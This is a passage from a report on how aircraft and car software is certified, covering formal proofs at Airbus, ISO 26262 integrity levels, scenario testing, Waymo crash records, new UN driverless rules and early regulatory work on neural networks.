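Neither tool removes the doubts that Littlewood and Strigini raised about proofs in 1993. A proof can contain mistakes, and the formal description it relies on may not match the aircraft or its surroundings. If the rudder limit should have been 20 degrees, the proof above would still be valid even though the aircraft had the wrong limit. Because Caveat and Astrée analyse source code, the company also has to show separately that the compiler has translated it faithfully.

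Companies had a financial reason to accept these limits. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013) reports that replacing testing with formal verification was cost-effective for both Airbus and Dassault, mainly because it saved time on work that engineers had to repeat during maintenance. After a small change, a computer can rerun most of the proofs. All five authors worked for companies or institutes with a stake in these methods, but a manufacturer has little reason to keep using a technique that loses it money.

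### Whether the standard held proof back

DO-178 created the demand for MC/DC, but formal verification came from universities and publicly funded laboratories. The nineteen years between DO-178B and DO-333 suggest that the standard delayed the use of formal verification.

The history of individual companies makes a long delay less likely. Lockheed Martin used SPARK, a programming language and toolset designed for proof, on control software for the C-130J military transport in 1997, according to Military Embedded Systems. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, 2009) reports that Airbus presented its first research results in this area around 1999 and started using formal techniques on real products in 2001. That is quick for a safety-critical industry, and DO-178B was in force the whole time.

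The methods themselves were not ready much sooner. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. Even in 2017, Correnson's *From 80% to 99%* described work with Airbus to raise the share of proofs that Frama-C, Caveat's successor, could complete automatically. For a program that requires 10,000 proofs, an increase from 80% to 99% would leave engineers 1,900 fewer to finish by hand.

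The technology probably accounts for most of the delay at Airbus, but that may not be true of smaller companies. Airbus could work with French public laboratories and had enough at stake to argue its case with the authorities. A small supplier that wanted to use proof under DO-178B had to make the same case with far fewer resources, and if it gave up, it left no record. The industry evidently saw a problem, because it began revising DO-178B in 2005, in large part to accommodate newer practices, including formal verification.

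The standard's influence shows more clearly in the kind of proof that companies adopted. Duprat and colleagues wrote that Airbus had introduced formal methods "quietly". The company proved, one function at a time, what its unit tests had previously checked, and left most of its development process alone, which made it easier to ask for certification credit. A proof about how several systems behave together might prevent worse accidents, but it would not replace evidence that the company was already paying for. Certification therefore seems to have favoured proofs that cut the cost of existing evidence over proofs that would have added new evidence, with Astrée as a partial exception.

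The tools have continued to improve. *Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis* (Miné and Delmas, 2015) describes work to extend this analysis to programs that do several things at once, where errors can depend on exact timing. The pressure to automate is strong because the A380's avionics contain more than 100 million lines of code, according to *Formal Verification of Critical Aerospace Software* (2012). By 2018, Airbus had been introducing formal techniques for over a decade, but only for some of its avionics products, according to *Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues. It is hard to establish from public sources how much of its software Airbus now proves instead of testing.

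New programming languages face the same delay on a smaller scale. Rust prevents many of the memory errors that engineers must look for in C, which should make it attractive for aircraft. But a company that wants to use Rust for level A software needs a way to measure MC/DC in it. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) traces the demand for such measurement in avionics directly to DO-178C. Kvalsvik showed that GCC's new feature can measure MC/DC in Rust programs, although GCC's support for Rust was still experimental in that release.

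## Functional safety research in the car industry

American carmakers certify their own cars, so they can sell a new model with new software without asking a regulator first. They certify against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces through tests, investigations and recalls. In the European Union, authorities must test and approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

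NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) says that the federal standards have to be practicable and stated in objective terms, with objective test procedures. That works well for stopping distances, but it is hard to write a test that shows a brake controller has no design mistakes. Carmakers mostly deal with such mistakes through ISO 26262, an industry standard on *functional safety*, the part of safety that depends on electrical and electronic systems behaving correctly when faults occur. The International Organization for Standardization published it in 2011 and revised it in 2018.

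No American law requires carmakers to follow ISO 26262. They do so largely because they write it into contracts with their suppliers, and because a company that ignored it would have trouble defending itself in court after an accident. So the demand for evidence comes mainly from customers and liability law, and less from regulators.

### From a hazard to an integrity level

Engineers start with a hazard analysis. They list the ways a system could malfunction, combine each with a driving situation, and rate each combination on three scales. *Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries), and *exposure* from E0 (the situation almost never occurs) to E4 (very often). *Controllability* is how easily an average driver could avoid the harm, from C0 (easy) to C3 (very hard).

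The ratings determine an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how rigorous the development has to be. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut for the standard's table, which is to add up the three numbers. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total, or a zero on any scale, needs only ordinary quality management.

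Suppose a fault makes a car brake fully at 130 km/h on a motorway. If the driver one second (36 metres) behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars still collide at a relative speed of about 50 km/h. That could kill someone, so the severity is S3. Exposure is E4 because motorway driving takes up more than 10% of an average car's time on the road. Controllability is C3 because the driver in front cannot release the brakes and fewer than 90% of following drivers would avoid the crash. The total is 10, or level D. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) also lists some types of unwanted braking at this level, along with airbags that go off for no reason.

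But another analyst could reasonably object that the fault is dangerous only when someone is following closely, which happens during just 5% of driving time. That lowers the exposure to E3 and the level to C. If the analyst also thinks that 90% of following drivers would manage to stop or swerve, the level drops to B, even though the physics hasn't changed.

For each hazard with a level, the engineers write a *safety goal*, such as "the car must not brake fully without a valid command". Hardware and software requirements inherit the level of the goal they serve.

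### Random faults and design faults

ISO 26262 treats random hardware faults and systematic faults differently. Random hardware faults, such as a cracked solder joint or a corrupted memory cell, occur unpredictably, but engineers can estimate their rates from records of similar parts. Systematic faults are design mistakes, including all software bugs, and are present in every car with the same design.

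The standard sets numerical targets for random hardware faults:

| Target | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of faults that are harmless on their own or caught in time | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Share of the remaining faults that do not lie hidden until another fault occurs | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Dangerous failures per hour of operation | below 10^-7 | below 10^-7 | below 10^-8 |

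Suppose the electronics in a brake controller develop 500 faults per billion hours. If 99% are harmless or caught, the other 1% cause 5 dangerous failures per billion hours, or 5 × 10^-9 per hour, which is within the level D limit of 10^-8. If only 90% were harmless or caught, the rate would be 5 × 10^-8, five times the limit. In a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year, the level D limit allows about four dangerous failures a year for each safety goal.

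For systematic faults, the standard recommends methods, more strongly at higher levels. Much like DO-178C for aircraft software, it sets no failure rate for these faults. For example, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) reports that graceful degradation (falling back to a reduced but safe function) is the only method highly recommended for handling software errors at level C, and that independent parallel redundancy is also highly recommended at level D.

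Engineers can also split a level D requirement between two sufficiently independent components that each meet level B. This makes level D affordable, but it assumes that the components fail independently, and a similar assumption proved false when 27 students wrote programs from one specification. Running the same software on two computers protects well against a cracked solder joint in one of them, but gives no protection against a software bug, because both computers have it.

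### Research the standard encouraged

The ratings required data, because nobody can say whether a situation takes up 5% or 15% of driving time without measuring it. The German carmakers' association therefore gathered statistics and published a catalogue of driving situations with exposure ratings. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) describes this catalogue. It also shows how to derive a single worst-case variant to analyse, since carmakers sell one model in many variants and analysing each separately would be very expensive. Like much of the research on test coverage for aircraft software, this work makes compliance cheaper.

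Other researchers are trying to automate the analysis. *SAFARI* (2026) tested 18 configurations of language models on it. A few crude rules, such as giving the top severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, scored higher than 12 of the 18 on severity and 13 on controllability, but lower than all of them on exposure. On the final integrity level, the best model scored 0.261 and the rules scored 0.171. Language models are apparently not very good at this yet, though some of the difficulty must come from the ratings themselves, since reasonable people can easily disagree about them.

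The hardware targets gave companies a reason to pay for *fault injection*, in which engineers deliberately corrupt a signal or a memory cell to see whether the system detects it. The technique is much older than ISO 26262, but the standard recommends it as a way to get the evidence a company needs to claim that its system detects 99% of faults.

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, from the University of Illinois and the chipmaker Nvidia, applied fault injection to automated driving in *ML-Based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). They tested driving software from Nvidia and Baidu in simulation. Several weeks of random injection found no fault that endangered the car. The researchers then built a statistical model of how errors spread through the software, and used it to choose which faults to inject, and when, so that the errors would matter most. This method found 561 safety-critical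 faults in less than four hours.

The difference probably arises because driving software recalculates its plan many times a second, so the next calculation usually corrects an error. An error is dangerous only in certain situations, such as when the car ahead is already braking. Random tests can therefore find mostly harmless faults and still provide little evidence about the few that kill people. The results come from a single simulation study, but it is a good example of research that made the evidence both better and easier to obtain.

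ISO 26262 also requires a safety case, which has visibly affected academic work. Habli and colleagues observe that specific requirements in standards or guidelines typically drive studies of safety cases for AI, and they name the car industry first among their examples. Most of these studies address one narrow problem, such as whether a neural network detects pedestrians reliably. This focus makes the evidence stronger and more detailed, but leaves open how the parts of the overall safety argument fit together.

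### Harm without a fault

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. The designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was not watching the road.

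A hazard analysis for faults would probably not have prevented this, because the sensors worked and the software did what its designers had built it to do. The integrity levels also assume a driver who can step in. A fault that could kill in a common situation, but that nearly every driver can handle (S3, E4, C1), rates level B. Without a driver, the controllability becomes C3 and the fault rates level D. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes to base the controllability rating on recorded evidence from fault injection and studies of observers, so that a reviewer can trace it. But better fault ratings still don't cover a car that works as designed and misinterprets its sensor data.

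ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022, covers harm of this kind under the name *safety of the intended functionality*. Engineers look for foreseeable misuse and for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun or an unusual load on a lorry, that expose a weakness in the design. They then try to reduce both the situations they know to be dangerous and those whose danger nobody has recognised. They can fix known dangers or exclude them, for example by keeping the car off the road in heavy snow. They have to find the unknown ones first, and no analysis can show that none are left.

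For evaluating risk, ISO 21448 mostly refers back to ISO 26262, according to *Risk Management Core* (2023). UL 4600, a 2020 American standard for vehicles without a human driver, covers risk assessment explicitly. It is also built around a safety case, which must address long lists of topics or justify leaving any out. The lists make companies consider hazards they may have overlooked, such as flooded roads, but the standard does not prescribe a design or a pass mark. A separate specification, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI components in road vehicles.

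### Scenarios in place of miles

None of these standards specifies how a company should test for situations it has not yet met. German carmakers needed a way to do this to get type approval. The PEGASUS project ran from 2016 to 2019 and had 17 partners, including Audi, BMW, Daimler, Volkswagen, Bosch and the German Aerospace Center. It cost about €34.5 million, of which the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs paid a little under half and the partners the rest.

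The PEGASUS project produced a method for testing a system that drives by itself on motorways, and a database of traffic situations drawn from recorded driving, accident data and simulator studies. Engineers first describe a situation in words, such as another car cutting in ahead. They then describe it with a few quantities (the self-driving car's speed, the gap between the two cars and the difference in their speeds), find the range of each in real traffic, and pick exact values to simulate. They repeat some runs on a test track and on public roads to check the simulator.

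With 20 values for each of three quantities there are 8,000 combinations, which a computer can handle easily. With ten quantities there are 20^10, or about ten trillion, so much of the research is about choosing which ones to run. Testers can then estimate a crash rate by multiplying how often each situation occurs by the share of runs that end in a crash, and adding up the results. For example, if very tight cut-ins happen once in 1,000 hours and the car crashes in one of 10,000 simulated cases, they contribute

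10^-3 × 10^-4 = 10^-7

crashes per hour. Observing that rate on the road would take tens of millions of hours of driving.

As with reactor event trees, the calculated risk leaves out any situation that nobody has listed. The simulator also has to reproduce whatever confuses the car's sensors, which is difficult for things like glare and spray. Motorways are the easiest case, because traffic flows one way and there are few pedestrians. A successor project, VVM, ran from 2019 to 2023, funded by the same ministry and its industrial partners, and extended the approach to city junctions. It delivered a framework that links test results to a structured safety argument, which is closer to what an authority has to judge. But neither project could determine how many situations are enough, and it isn't clear that anyone can.

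### What the miles show

The alternative to scenarios is to drive and count crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how many miles that would take. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10^-8), or about 275 million, miles without a death, according to the formula already used for flight software. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

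That distance assumes the most favourable case, in which nobody dies. Allowing for one death raises it to about 435 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock estimated that showing a 20% improvement over human drivers would take around 11 billion miles. They concluded that test driving alone could not show the cars to be safe before people started using them.

Commercial fleets have since made the mileage figures less discouraging. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported 170.7 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025 in four metropolitan areas, and passed 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). This appears to be the largest published record of driverless operation.

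The most detailed analyses cover only part of Waymo's driving. In the first 7.1 million miles, its cars were in 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have been, and in 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a later study that covered 56.7 million miles and split the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

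Waymo employees wrote both studies, and the human benchmark involves many choices, such as how to correct for minor crashes that people never report. Insurance claims avoid part of that problem. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in the same areas. Against newer cars with modern driver assistance, a tougher comparison, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. Waymo took part in this study too, with the insurer Swiss Re, but an insurer has its own reasons to get claim rates right, and a gap this large would remain even if the benchmark were off by a good deal.

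The record is too short to show whether the cars prevent deaths. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, fewer than two deaths would be expected in 170.7 million miles, and even a record with no deaths would fall short of the 275 million miles they calculated were needed. At the injury rate they used (77 per 100 million miles), about 130 injuries would be expected over the same distance, which is more than enough to detect a large improvement. Concluding that the cars also prevent deaths requires assuming that whatever reduces injuries reduces deaths similarly. That is plausible, but deaths could have different causes.

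The record also mixes many versions of the software and covers only one company in a few mostly warm cities, so it is weak evidence about how safely the cars would drive in snow and even weaker evidence about a competitor's cars.

Between June 2025 and the end of that year, companies reported to NHTSA 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. NHTSA says its follow-up contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls by July 2026. Because the counts don't include miles driven, they don't give a crash rate and are better for spotting a particular defect than for comparing the cars with human drivers.

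Mileage evidence also becomes available only after cars are on the road. Somebody had to allow the first driverless cars to drive there without any, and each new company starts with none of its own.

### Who has to write a safety case

In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules require a manufacturer to argue in a safety case that its system poses no unreasonable risk, run an audited safety management system, show that its simulations are credible, and monitor its cars after sale. The system has to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a UN News report reprinted by Global Issues.

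According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley notes that the draft set no quantitative performance limits. The draft does say that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which is a clear aim, but no amount of testing can prove that a system meets it.

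Such wording affects what a manufacturer has to find out. Before the vote, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question. A broader definition would create more demand for research on detecting animals than the present one does.

The rules' legal force varies by country because the forum adopted them under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement, which include Japan, the UK and the EU's members, recognise each other's approvals, so a safety case accepted in one will count in the others. The United States, Canada and China voted for the same rules under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a UN official expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027.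 UN News gave a date about a month after the vote, but this may refer only to the 1998 version.

The EU has had its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). China is writing mandatory national standards that build on the UN rules and add more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The act leaves it to later regulations to specify what evidence a company must submit, so it does not itself require a safety case.

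American federal law doesn't require one either. The UN vote did not change that, and Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations. In March 2026 NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving, which must meet the usual test of objectivity.

A House bill, the U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), would go further by banning the sale of any automated driving system that lacks a safety case. The case would have to describe the hardware, the conditions the system is designed for, the hazard analysis, and the manufacturer's own acceptance criteria. NHTSA would have to issue a standard requiring this by 30 September 2027. A House panel advanced the bill on 10 February despite union resistance, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

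Brooks (2026) objected in testimony that an earlier draft of the bill would allow commercial deployment without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities". The bill as introduced only partly addresses this objection, because the manufacturer would have to hand over its safety case only if NHTSA asked for it. The bill also lets NHTSA set "objective content requirements" for the safety case, which fits the American tradition. An official can check objectively that a safety case contains a hazard analysis, but it takes judgement to decide whether the analysis has found the right hazards, and the bill would not require anyone at NHTSA to make that judgement before the cars went on sale.

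## Certifying neural networks in aircraft and cars

A neural network that spots other aircraft in camera images is software, so DO-178C applies to it in principle, but the standard's main checks reveal very little about how the network will behave. Aviation authorities encountered this problem several years before anyone proposed safety cases for frontier AI, and their response is probably the closest precedent for such safety cases.

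A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and, in many networks, replaces a negative total with zero. Engineers write the code that does this arithmetic, but an automatic process called training sets the weights, adjusting them until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples.

Neural networks break the traceability that DO-178C relies on. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), a trained network is itself the most detailed description of what it should do, so engineers can trace the code back to that description but no further.

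Structural coverage fails in a different way. The program runs the same few lines of code for every neuron, and often the only decision in them is whether the neuron's total input is negative. In a network of 300 neurons, a single test image will almost certainly produce both outcomes, so it can satisfy MC/DC for that code. But it tries only one of the 2^300 (about 10^90) possible combinations of neurons being on or off.

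The regulations themselves fit neural networks better. They require a system to perform its intended function without unacceptable hazards, and the FAA expects that to be adequate for networks that don't change in service, but a means of compliance is still missing. Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) likewise find that machine learning has "fundamental incompatibilities" with traditional design assurance, not with the goal of a safe aircraft.

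### Proving a property of a small network

One possible substitute is proof, which Airbus already used for ordinary code. The best-known result concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers stored the best manoeuvre for each situation in tables of about 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft computer, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce them in about 3 megabytes.

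Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights. Its five inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options (no action, or a weak or strong turn to either side), and the drone follows the one with the lowest score.

*Reluplex* (Guy Katz and colleagues, 2017) proved several properties of these networks. One is that "no action" never gets the lowest score when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone.

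A very small network shows how such a proof works. Suppose the input *x* lies between −1 and 1, one neuron outputs max(0, *x*), another outputs max(0, −*x*), and the network adds the two. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so a tool that tracks only ranges, as in the simple version of Astrée's method, can prove only that the sum is at most 2. Splitting the problem by the sign of *x* gives a tighter bound. The sum is *x* if *x* is positive or zero and −*x* if *x* is negative, so it is at most 1 in both cases.

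Once a tool assumes which neurons output zero, the rest is linear arithmetic, which computers handle well. But the tool cannot check 2^300 combinations one by one. Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property and splits a neuron into its two cases only when necessary, which often rules out huge numbers of combinations at once. If no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the range. Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as networks grow.

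Checking the head-on property took about eight hours of computing across the 42 networks it applied to. Checking another property, about a distant and much slower aircraft, took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and the tool timed out on four more.

These are real proofs about trained networks, but they cover less than they seem to. The head-on property assumes that the aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and each flying at least 960 feet per second, so their paths would meet in under a second, too soon for a turn to help much. The proof also covers only one piece of advice, not the flight path that a series of them would produce. And Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, whose rounding errors could in principle invalidate a proof.

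Tools have improved since then, and the best now settle most of the ACAS Xu questions in seconds. VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, is among the largest networks in the annual competition for such tools. But the proofs for it usually cover only tiny changes to one image, sometimes to just a few pixels, whereas an ACAS Xu proof covers a whole range of situations.

Developers of the leading closed models do not publish the models' sizes, but Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025, has about a trillion weights, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 75 million times as many as an ACAS Xu network. These ratios understate the difficulty for verification tools, because nobody has written the property to prove. "Do what the developer intends" does not translate into a few inequalities the way "never choose no action when an aircraft is straight ahead" does.

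### Research before the rules

EASA took part in research on neural networks before it proposed any rules for them. Between July 2019 and May 2021 it ran two joint projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software based on neural networks. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes both. The example in the first project was a system that guides landings by camera, and in the second it was a system that detects other aircraft.

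Daedalean was preparing to certify a product of the second kind. EASA therefore learned from engineers who had built such a system, but Daedalean was also helping to shape the evidence requirements it would later have to meet as an applicant. EASA and Daedalean did add a disclaimer to their second report that its contents created no expectation of approval.

The main result was a development process shaped like a W. Engineers usually draw development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests. The projects added a second V for data and training. Engineers choose the data, plan the training, train the network and check it on data held back from training. They then convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and check it again, because the conversion can change its behaviour. Finally, an independent reviewer checks that the team used the data correctly throughout.

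The process shows where evidence is needed, but not always how to get it. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (Christensen, 2025) reports criticism that engineers can verify some of EASA's objectives only by experiment and others not at all.

EASA's next project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), looked for methods that could fill these gaps. It ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with a budget of about €1.46 million, according to EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)*. The EU's Horizon Europe programme funded the project and EASA managed it. The partners were Airbus Protect, an Airbus subsidiary; LNE, the French national testing laboratory; and Numalis, which sells tools for verifying neural networks. Airbus Protect and Numalis therefore had a commercial interest in the findings.

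*MLEAP*, by Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, summarises a team's trials of methods on air traffic speech recognition, aircraft damage inspection and ACAS Xu. The team identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative, but no tool could isolate even a few of them, so experts still have to interpret the results. Judging completeness objectively would require knowing everything the aircraft might encounter.

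The team also tested *generalisation bounds*, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a network can do on new data than on the data engineers used to choose it. In the simplest bound, engineers use *n* independent examples to choose one of *N* possible models. With 95% confidence, the model's true error rate exceeds its error rate on those examples by at most

√(ln(20*N*) / 2*n*)

For a single finished model (*N* = 1) and 15,000 fresh examples, the limit is one percentage point. But training chooses among all possible settings of the weights, so *N* counts all of those settings. With 13,000 weights of 32 bits each, *N* is 2^416,000, and even a million examples give a limit of 38 percentage points. With 138 million weights, the limit is about 3,900 points, which is meaningless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Belkacem and colleagues used more refined bounds and got precise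 results for moderately sized networks, but their results for deep networks were still inconclusive.

Fresh test data avoid this problem as long as engineers do not keep trying new models on the same data until one passes. But the argument still depends on the test data being representative of real flights.

An average error rate also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Suppose a network misses an aircraft in 5% of camera frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing ten frames in a row is about one in ten trillion. If haze causes them, the chance could be close to 5%. Belkacem and colleagues list the distribution of the remaining errors among the problems developers need to address. They also found that most of the robustness properties engineers can verify today are local, meaning they hold only near particular inputs.

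MLEAP is a good example of anticipatory research because it began before EASA had a rule or a standard method to defend. It cost less than a hundredth of what the NRC spent on research in 1981 alone, even before adjusting for inflation.

The FAA took a similar route. According to Daedalean, it and the FAA published a 140-page study of neural networks for landing guidance in 2022. The FAA's roadmap followed in 2024, after an advisory committee asked for clearer direction for industry. The roadmap concludes that no one can yet specify a single type of evidence for all AI applications. The FAA instead plans to learn from individual projects, starting with low-risk functions, experimental aircraft and small drones. In the meantime, it will write special guidance for each project.

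### Where the rules stand in late 2026

In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07. They cover AI that assists people or works with them under human oversight. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they apply to supervised learning (in which a network learns from labelled examples) and unsupervised learning. EASA postponed specifications for generative AI and for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward.

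The specifications are generic, and Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA had promised a second proposal in 2026 to build them into the rules for each part of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and mentioned neither an adopted rule nor a second proposal. EASA's non-binding guidance has moved faster. A draft third edition, published in June, adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

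Two industry bodies that develop aviation standards, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, are writing the detailed standard. They set up a joint committee in 2019 with members from companies, authorities and universities. The committee first documented why existing standards did not work for machine learning, then began ARP6983/ED-324, which would do for learned components roughly what DO-178C does for ordinary software.

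The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). At the time, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Even if the committee meets that date, it will have spent about seven years on a standard that covers a small part of machine learning.

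The draft covers only supervised networks that stop learning before they enter service, and only functions up to level C, where a failure would at worst be major, not hazardous or catastrophic. Language models do not obviously fit this scope, and even the committee's gap analysis of reinforcement learning is not scheduled until June 2027.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS

For cars, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full standard. It adapts two existing standards to AI components, because a network can cause harm through a fault, which ISO 26262 covers, or without one, which ISO 21448 covers. Engineers have to derive requirements for the network from the car's safety goals, manage the data sets as carefully as the software, and argue that the remaining errors are acceptable,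 though each company still has to decide what error rate it can defend.

A method from the University of York, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), shows in more detail how to build such an argument. It has six stages, each of which produces part of a safety case. For a network that detects pedestrians, they might look like this:

| Stage | What the engineers do |
|---|---|
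| Scope | Establish that the car relies on the network to locate people on a crossing |
| Safety requirements | State how far away, how accurately and in what light it must locate them |
| Data | Justify the choice of images, including rare cases such as wheelchair users at night |
| Training | Explain the choice of model and show that it meets the requirements on development data |
| Verification | Test it independently on images that the developers did not use |
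| Deployment | Test it in the car and watch for conditions outside the stated scope |

AMLAS restores a kind of traceability, because engineers who cannot link a weight to a requirement can still link the requirement to the data and the data to a test result. The safety argument can still fail if they overlook a type of pedestrian, since the training and test images may then both leave it out.

The method depends on the first row of the table. The engineers know what the car will use the network for, so they can work out which errors would hurt someone. Habli and colleagues, some of whom developed AMLAS, use it for models with a specific purpose and treat general-purpose models separately. The developer of a general-purpose model builds it without a particular final system in mind, and so has no basis for most of the requirements in the second row.

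### Frozen networks with a backup

Regulators and standards writers have mostly made networks certifiable by restricting them. The FAA distinguishes *learned* AI, whose weights stay fixed in service, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing, and considers learning AI a research topic that may need new regulations. In slides, NASA researchers recommend starting with simple uses that are not safety-critical, then moving on to functions whose outputs someone can check and override (NASA, 2023).

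Freezing a network's weights keeps the evidence valid, because the test results apply to the exact network that flies. A new version needs new evidence, so the cost of assurance limits how often a company can update. Frontier AI developers also release models with fixed weights, but freezing achieves less there because the models' behaviour depends heavily on the instructions, documents and tools that users supply.

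The limit at level C makes the testing problem much smaller. In large aircraft, the usual target for a major failure is about one in 100,000 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, compared with 3 billion hours for a catastrophic failure. The draft standard does not require exactly this test, but the committee does equate safety in machine learning largely with measured performance. DO-178C avoided measuring how often software fails. Measurement has returned with machine learning, and at level C it is at least conceivable.

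A conventional backup can reduce the burden further. If an ordinary program rejects any rudder command beyond 25 degrees, engineers can prove that the limit holds without understanding the network that issues the commands. This works only when a simple program can detect a bad output. No simple program can detect that a network has missed an aircraft in a photograph, because the program would first have to find the aircraft.

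PilotEye, which Daedalean developed with the avionics firm Avidyne, fits all these restrictions. According to AOPA, a pilots' association, it supplements existing traffic-avoidance systems by watching for other aircraft, birds and parachutes and alerting the pilot. If it misses something, the pilot is usually no worse off than without it, unless they have come to rely on it and look outside less often.

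Even this modest product has taken years to certify. Avidyne applied for certification in December 2021, according to Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes*, a company account. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) reported that the authorities had completed two of four audits at level C by June 2025, and that the companies expected approval by the end of that year. The product was still in certification in October, and it is unclear from public announcements whether it was later approved. In January 2026 the aerospace company Destinus (2026) announced that it had bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs, partly to speed up its defence work.

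The restrictions have let regulators and companies begin to gain experience with neural networks without relying on one to keep an airliner safe. This experience has not produced the evidence needed to certify a network for a critical function, and machine learning still does not fly commercial aircraft, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*.

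Regulators have been less cautious with cars, although the first international approvals for hands-off driving were also narrow. In 2021 German authorities approved a Mercedes system for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, with a driver ready to take over. But American self-certification let robotaxi companies use neural networks to perceive the road in cars with no driver. This allowed Waymo to build up its injury record, and aviation has no comparable service experience with neural networks. It also exposed other road users to a risk that aviation regulators have so far refused to let passengers take.

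## Regulator funding and industry funding of safety research

Waymo employees wrote studies of the company's crash record, and Daedalean helped EASA work out what evidence companies like Daedalean should have to supply. The objection that such research isn't independent could refer to who pays for it, who chooses the question, who does the work, or who may publish the results. A national laboratory could, for example, test a new fuel with the industry's money, on a question the regulator chose, and still need the manufacturer's permission to publish.

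The table gives the usual answers for each industry. The budgets are only a rough guide to scale, because one covers a whole agency and the other two each cover a single European project.

| | Nuclear power | Aviation | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Electricity companies, through fees to the NRC and through EPRI; taxpayers for the rest | Manufacturers for most certification evidence; taxpayers for the FAA's technical centre | Carmakers and suppliers for most of it; governments for some joint projects and inquiries |
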